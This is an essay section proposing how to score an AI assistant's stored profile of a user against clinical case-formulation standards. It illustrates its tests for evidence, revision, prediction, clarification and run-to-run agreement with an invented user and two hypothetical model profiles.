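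## How could an AI user model be scored by clinical standards?

Nobody has published a tested method for scoring a general assistant's user model by clinical standards. The method proposed below combines criteria from clinical rating scales with scoring rules from AI benchmarks, and no one has validated the combination.

The closest published proposal, *From Personalization to Therapeutic Continuity* (Jewell, McAlister and colleagues, 2026), uses the logic of case formulation to organise a mental health app's memory into events, recurring patterns, stable background and the user's current state. A recurring pattern, such as withdrawing from friends when mood is low, is close to the mechanism in a formulation. The app would treat a new pattern as a "candidate" until it had recurred in several sessions and more than one kind of evidence supported it. The user's own reports would count for more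 than the app's inferences, and later contradictions would weaken or retire the pattern. Jewell and colleagues also list possible measures, such as how often an app retires a pattern after contrary evidence. They haven't tested the framework or set its numerical thresholds. Several of them have professional or financial ties to Yuna, the app they use as their example.

A narrower proposal covers only reliability. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, had three models rate states such as arousal in 552 segments of call-centre recordings, four times each. Only 31 of the 213 measures were repeatable enough to meet their criteria. They argue that a system shouldn't adapt to a user based on a single score that might differ if the model ran again.

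### Which clinical standards carry over

The standard of fit with evidence applies unchanged to AI user models. A claim about a user needs support from something the user wrote or did, just as a claim about Marta does.

A user model can also be scored on coherence. For example, a profile shouldn't list both night shifts and a 7 a.m. start as current. But coherence is a weak standard, because a set of wrong guesses can be consistent.

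A claim is testable only if it implies something about what the user will later write or choose, as "is allergic to fish" does. A profile loses little by leaving out a claim like "values authenticity", which implies hardly anything about either.

Revision deserves more weight than clinicians' scales give it, because an assistant may keep using a profile for years.

Usefulness and collaboration also matter, but a rater can't judge them from a profile's text. Testing usefulness requires comparing replies written with and without the profile, and testing collaboration requires watching a user try to correct an entry.

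Coverage should not be scored for AI user models the way it is for clinical formulations. An assistant that formats someone's rota rarely needs a causal account of that person, so giving it a point for each of the four contents that Sørbye and colleagues counted would reward it for inventing one.

Some AI researchers use a standard close to coverage. *MemAudit* (2026) tests how much of a simulated user's hidden state a memory system makes recoverable, using 31 dimensions on which that user has a definite stance. This test catches assistants that complete a task but retain nothing useful from it. But a developer who optimised for recovery alone would have no reason to leave anything out. A better standard than coverage is whether the profile includes the facts that the user stated and will probably need again.

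### Rich and minimal user models

The strongest argument for a rich user model comes from agents, which make bookings and purchases on a person's behalf. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book their usual restaurant for tomorrow. The agent can work out which restaurant they mean if it has their past reservations. Otherwise it has to ask or guess. The benchmark therefore gives agents a history of 3,051 events from a simulated user's phone. *How Advanced AI Systems Are Personalized* (2025), a brief from the US digital rights organisation CDT, reports that developers have begun to make the broader claim that more personalisation will make AI systems more helpful and reliable.

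Supporters of minimal models would limit the profile to what the current task requires. *What should AI forget?* (2026) accepts that remembering people's roles and projects can save them time, but warns that a system may keep sensitive information, reveal it to anyone who gets into the account, or use it to draw inappropriate inferences. In the ordinary-use tests in *FORGETMENOT* (2026), ChatGPT stored 81% of the personal attributes that came up, and 91% of those about health, although the user had not set out to have them stored. Claude stored 31% overall but all of the financial attributes.

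Even a harmless entry in a user model can cause problems outside the task it came from. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) examines stored preferences such as "keep it brief", which a user may express once about something trivial. The assistant then applies the preference to a question about health or money and leaves out information the user needs to make a decision.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because "rich" can mean either many records or deep explanations. In *iPrefBench*, agents have to infer habits and facts, such as a usual restaurant or the games console that a new controller must fit. An agent can infer all of these correctly without knowing why the user likes the restaurant. So the argument for agents supports keeping more records, but hardly supports storing motives or causes.

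The disagreement about records is harder to settle, since a list of restaurants and pharmacies can reveal a religion or an illness. A reasonable compromise is to use each record only for the tasks that need it, so that an agent booking dinner can see past reservations but not a conversation about a divorce. Mental health apps are the main exception on causes, because their users want help with a recurring problem and a tentative explanation may be part of the service.

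### How a clinical interview differs from a chat

Marta's psychologist can reasonably speculate about her fear of contempt because she asked him to explain her panic. She knows he is assessing her, and he is accountable for his conclusions. If he used AI in her care, she would be entitled to know how and to have a real chance to decline, according to guidance in the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* (2026). A person who asks an assistant for a recipe has not agreed to a psychological assessment. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026), which infers personality profiles from public chat logs, acknowledges that the users did not provide their conversations for that purpose. It also warns against treating the profiles as reliable assessments of individuals.

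The evidence differs as much as the consent does. A psychologist asks questions, so he can tell a denial from silence. He learns something if he asks Marta whether she drinks and she says no, but a user never mentioning alcohol to an assistant is almost no evidence about whether that user drinks.

Chats are also a biased sample of a person's life. Someone may ask about insomnia after one bad night and write nothing after twenty good ones. Many messages aren't about the user. An assistant therefore needs stronger evidence than a psychologist would to make the same inference, and a scoring method should accept "unknown" as a valid entry.

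### One user, two profiles

Owen is an invented hospital porter who sends an assistant six messages over two months.

| Date | What Owen writes |
|---|---|
| 3 March | He is a porter on night shifts, wants his rota as a table and likes short answers |
| 14 March | He wants a notice about a broken lift translated into French |
| 27 March | He wants ideas for quick dinners without fish, because he is allergic to it |
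| 6 April | He has moved permanently from nights to days and needs a new rota |
| 17 April | He has slept badly since the move and asks what might help |
| 30 April | He wants a polite message asking to swap a Saturday shift |

Two models then write profiles of him. The next table sorts their claims into the four parts of a formulation. "Problems" here includes needs and circumstances, because most of what an assistant stores isn't a symptom.

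| Claim | Part | Support | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a hospital porter | Problems and needs | 3 March | Yes | Yes |
| Likes short answers | Problems and needs | 3 March | Yes | Yes |
| Asked once for a French translation | Problems and needs | 14 March | Yes | Yes |
| Is allergic to fish | Problems and needs | 27 March | Yes | Yes |
| Has slept badly recently | Problems and needs | 17 April | Yes | Yes |
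| Has worked days since 6 April, when he says the bad sleep began | Precipitating event | 6 and 17 April | Yes | Yes |
| Is learning French | Problems and needs | None | Yes | No |
| Left nights because he was burning out | Precipitating event | None | Yes | No |
| Has been an anxious sleeper since childhood | Predisposing event | None | Yes | Unknown |
| Lies awake for fear of letting colleagues down | Mechanism | None | Yes | Unknown |

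A coverage score ranks Model A first because it covers all four parts, while Model B covers two. The over-inference rate that Sun and colleagues use in MirageBench ranks Model B first, because four of Model A's ten claims (40%) lack support and none of Model B's six do.

Over-inference is the better guide here, because Model A filled its two extra parts entirely with guesses. If Owen asks about sleep again, an assistant relying on those guesses might reassure him about his colleagues when he needs advice on adjusting to a new shift.

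Leaving the mechanism blank is a good answer, but Model B could also say "His body clock may still be adjusting." This goes one common-sense step beyond Owen's messages, and a judge using Sun and colleagues' classes would probably accept it as reasonable. Model B would then cover three parts with no over-inference. But the assistant can suggest this explanation in a reply about sleep without storing it as a fact about Owen.

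The over-inference rate also has weaknesses. Model A could halve its rate to 4 ÷ 20, or 20%, by adding ten trivial facts from Owen's messages while keeping its four guesses. A model that wrote nothing would make no unsupported claims. A scorer should therefore report the number of unsupported claims as well as the rate, and check that the profile includes the facts Owen will probably need again. His allergy is the most important, because omitting it could hurt him far more than a wrong belief about French.

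Two people may also disagree about what counts as support. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), two researchers rated how well dialogues supported 50 user profiles that GPT-4o had extracted. The intraclass correlation for the average of their ratings was .838 for the user's attitude to the assistant but .553 for the user's inferred goal. By the Spearman-Brown formula, .553 corresponds to about .38 for a single rater. At least two people should therefore classify the inferential claims, and the scorer should publish how often they agreed.

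Four further tests can show more about each profile. Their results shouldn't be added into a total, because accurate predictions could then offset a made-up account of the user's childhood.

### Test 1: new evidence

The tester starts from the profile of 30 April and adds one new message from Owen, then restores the profile and tries another:

- **Confirming:** He mentions that his alarm goes off at six for work. The profile should stay as it is.
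- **Irrelevant:** He asks how to get wine out of a carpet. Again, nothing should change.
- **Contradicting:** He has gone back to nights for good. The profile should replace the day shifts and mark the bad sleep as something to check, because it began with them. The other claims should stay.

Like the evidence sensitivity index in BeliefShift, the score subtracts unwarranted changes from warranted ones:

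revision score = share of outdated claims that the model changed − share of sound claims that it changed

Suppose Model B responds to the contradicting message by replacing the claim about day shifts, but keeps the claim about bad sleep and drops the claim that Owen likes short answers. It has changed one of two outdated claims and one of four sound ones, so it scores 1/2 − 1/4 = 0.25. A perfect revision scores 1. The tester should also report the two shares separately. The confirming and irrelevant messages make no claims outdated, so only the share of sound claims changed applies to them.

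Each inference in Model A's profile needs its own contradicting message. For example, Owen might write that he loved working nights and left only because the hospital cut the night team. Model A should then remove the claim about burnout from his profile.

Some messages neither confirm nor contradict an entry in the user's profile. If Owen mentions that he has become a father, he may or may not still want short answers. The survey by Li and colleagues suggests that any one preference will usually last through a life event, so the old entry should stay in the profile, but with lower confidence.

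### Test 2: later messages

A profile that describes Owen well should help to predict what he writes next. Before May begins, someone who hasn't seen the profiles lists things he might write about. One language model then estimates the probability of each, using Model A's profile, Model B's profile and no profile in turn. The score is the improvement in the Brier score, the measure of forecasting error used to test GUM:

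prediction score = Brier score without a profile − Brier score with the profile

With invented figures, the result might look like this:

| Event in May | With A's profile | With B's profile | No profile | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owen asks for help with French | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 | No |
| He mentions his sleep | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 | Yes |
| He worries about letting colleagues down | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | No |
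| **Brier score (lower is better)** | **0.30** | **0.06** | **0.27** | |

Model B's profile improves the predictions a great deal, while Model A's makes them slightly worse than having no profile.

The assistant that talks to Owen in May must not use either profile. If it kept offering him French vocabulary, he might well reply about French, and the prediction would have come true because of the assistant's prompting.

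Failed predictions are also weak evidence against a claim, because Owen could be learning French at an evening class and never mention it to the assistant. The test works best for claims about what he will ask an assistant to do, which are the claims an assistant most needs.

Testing a mechanism requires predictions that differ between rival explanations. If Owen lies awake for fear of letting colleagues down, he should sleep worst before busy shifts. If his body clock is still adjusting, his sleep should improve over a few weeks however busy he is. He would be expected to mention sleep again under either explanation, so his mentioning it doesn't help choose between them. A few messages will rarely settle the question, which is another reason to leave the mechanism blank.

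### Test 3: asking when evidence is thin

An assistant that records "unknown" should act accordingly. Ning and colleagues provide a scoring rule for this. They divide the details missing from a request into those an agent can infer from the user's history and those that only the user can supply, and then calculate two figures:

recall = necessary details the agent asked for ÷ all details that only the user could supply

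precision = necessary details the agent asked for ÷ all questions it asked

Suppose Owen wants dinner delivered when he gets home tomorrow. The assistant needs to ask him when that will be and how much he wants to spend, but his allergy is already in his profile. If it asks when he will be home and whether he has any allergies, and guesses his budget, its recall is 1/2 because it asked one of the two necessary questions. Its precision is also 1/2 because only one of the two questions it asked was necessary.

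Current agents guess too much. Ning and colleagues tested seven on 130 tasks. The best, Claude Opus 5, carried out 91.6% of the required operations but got everything right for the user in only 47.7% of tasks. Its recall was about 44%, the highest of the seven, and precision ranged from 60% to 77%. Telling agents to clarify the request first raised recall and success but also led to more unnecessary questions. The benchmark is stricter than everyday use in that its designers chose answers that differed from the apps' default settings where they could, whereas real users are often happy with the defaults.

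A profile could make the problem worse. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognise an ambiguous question but rarely ask for clarification, and that giving them retrieved documents makes them ask even less, whether or not the question is ambiguous. If stored facts about a user have the same effect, Owen's profile might stop the assistant from asking about his budget, even though the profile doesn't mention it. The tester should run the same requests with and without the profile.

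People don't always want an AI to ask about their preferences. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, showed people 500 dialogues and collected about 1,500 choices between different kinds of reply. A reply that simply acted on the user's preference won 90% of choices when the preference was settled, but only 8.5% when the evidence was uncertain. The rest of the choices in uncertain cases mostly divided evenly between asking an open question, checking whether the old preference still held, and offering options that suited either case, so a scorer should accept any of these three replies when the evidence is uncertain.

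The assistant should also write its own reply in this test. Dey and colleagues tested eight models on uncertain cases. When the models chose from four replies, they picked an acceptable one 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they wrote their own replies, only 37% were acceptable. In most of the unacceptable replies, the models acted on the old preference as if nothing had changed.

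An assistant can also state its assumption. *Remembered as Brief* requires that a model not silently assume things about a user. "I've ordered for half past six, assuming you finish at six" gives Owen a chance to correct the time, so it deserves partial credit where a wrong guess would do little harm. Stating the assumption wouldn't be enough for a payment he couldn't reverse.

### Test 4: repeated runs on matched and mismatched users

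The last test adapts the Oslo comparison of matched and mismatched formulations. Each model writes five profiles of Owen and five of a second invented user, each in a separate conversation. Raters who don't know which user a profile describes then compare pairs of profiles on the seven-point similarity scale that Sørbye and colleagues used.

specificity score = average similarity for the same user − average similarity for different users

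The second user should resemble the first, as in Perry and colleagues' stricter comparison. If the first is a nurse who has just changed shifts, the second could be another. Suppose Model A's profiles of the same user average 6.1 for similarity, and its profiles of different users average 5.2 because it attributes burnout and a fear of failure to every shift worker. Its specificity score is the difference, 0.9. If Model B averages 6.0 and 2.6, its score is 3.4.

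Raters should compare descriptive and inferential claims separately, since the fish allergy alone could identify Owen. A model that makes no inferences should get an inferential score of "not applicable" rather than zero. A real test would also need many users, because running the models a hundred times on Owen would show how repeatable their profiles of him are but very little about anyone else.

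### Why agreement between runs is cheap

The first half of that comparison is not enough by itself, because Model A's five runs use the same model and the same six messages. If one run treats a single request as a habit, the others will probably do the same. All five could therefore produce the claim that Owen is learning French, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than five separate observers reaching that conclusion.

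Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, show how far repeatability and accuracy can diverge. They had models estimate personality from interviews with 518 people who had also completed a short personality questionnaire. Across three runs of GPT-4o mini, the ICC for conscientiousness was 1.00. In their tests with transcripts of different lengths, the same model's scores for that trait correlated with people's own answers at no more than about .21. The questionnaire has only ten items and is itself imprecise, which would lower the correlation, but it can't account for most of such a large gap. (These models are now old, and newer ones may be more accurate.)

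The ICC hides the problem because it counts every stable difference between people's scores as real. Suppose a model rates many users' anxiety, and the variance in its ratings has three sources:

- 1 unit from real differences between the users
- 3 units from mistakes about particular users that every run repeats
- 0.4 units from random variation between runs

The ICC for a single run is (1 + 3) ÷ 4.4, or .91, but real differences make up only 1 ÷ 4.4, or 23%, of the variance. Averaging ten runs cuts the random variance to 0.04, which raises the ICC to .99 but raises the share from real differences to only 25%.

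Pooling clinicians' ratings works better because clinicians make partly different mistakes, and the Spearman–Brown formula assumes that their errors are unrelated. Runs of one model break that assumption. If the errors of any two runs have a correlation of ρ, then *N* runs are worth this many independent ones:

effective number = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured ρ, the correlation between two runs' errors, using 2.5 million answers from 15 open models. The questions asked for rough estimates of quantities, so errors in opposite directions could cancel out. The correlation was .906, which makes 30 runs equivalent to 30 ÷ (1 + 29 × .906), or about 1.1, independent runs. Averaging 30 answers reduced the typical model's error by 1.7%, compared with 74% to 79% if the answers had been scattered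 independently around the right value.

The runs' random errors were independent, but all the runs scattered around the same wrong value. Letting copies of a model debate their answers reduced the spread between them by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged. Combining different models helped only a little, because their errors had a correlation of .591, which made 30 answers equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. The models were fairly small and were estimating quantities, so the exact figures won't apply to user profiles, but the reason their errors overlapped does.

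A model can also give the same wrong answer to a factual question repeatedly. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), researchers generated three more answers to each question. All three repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet's eight. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a hard science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

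Newer models usually reason at length before they answer, which may make their agreement even harder to interpret. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models and tested each on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, the chance rose from 38% to 51%. The models also made fewer mistakes with reasoning on, so it is still worth using. But when such a model does make a mistake about Owen, its other runs are more likely to repeat it.

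Repeated runs are more useful for finding claims to remove. If only two of Model A's five profiles mention burnout, Owen's messages don't compel that conclusion. Such disagreement can lower a claim's score, but agreement should raise it very little.

The same caution applies to models that act as judges. A scorer might ask several of them whether each claim has support and take a vote. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate that ten model judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports 2.2 for a panel of nine. Choosing better judges doesn't solve this. Three leading models from different companies were right on 91% to 93% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, but they shared so many of their errors that together they provided only as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

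Counting every judge's vote as a separate observation can change which user model appears better. When Hossain and colleagues counted votes this way, one system came out significantly better in up to 28% of samples where counting each comparison once showed no significant difference. Someone comparing Model A with Model B should therefore count each user once, however many runs, claims and judges are involved. People should also label a sample of the claims, and users should check the facts about themselves, since only Owen can say whether he is learning French.
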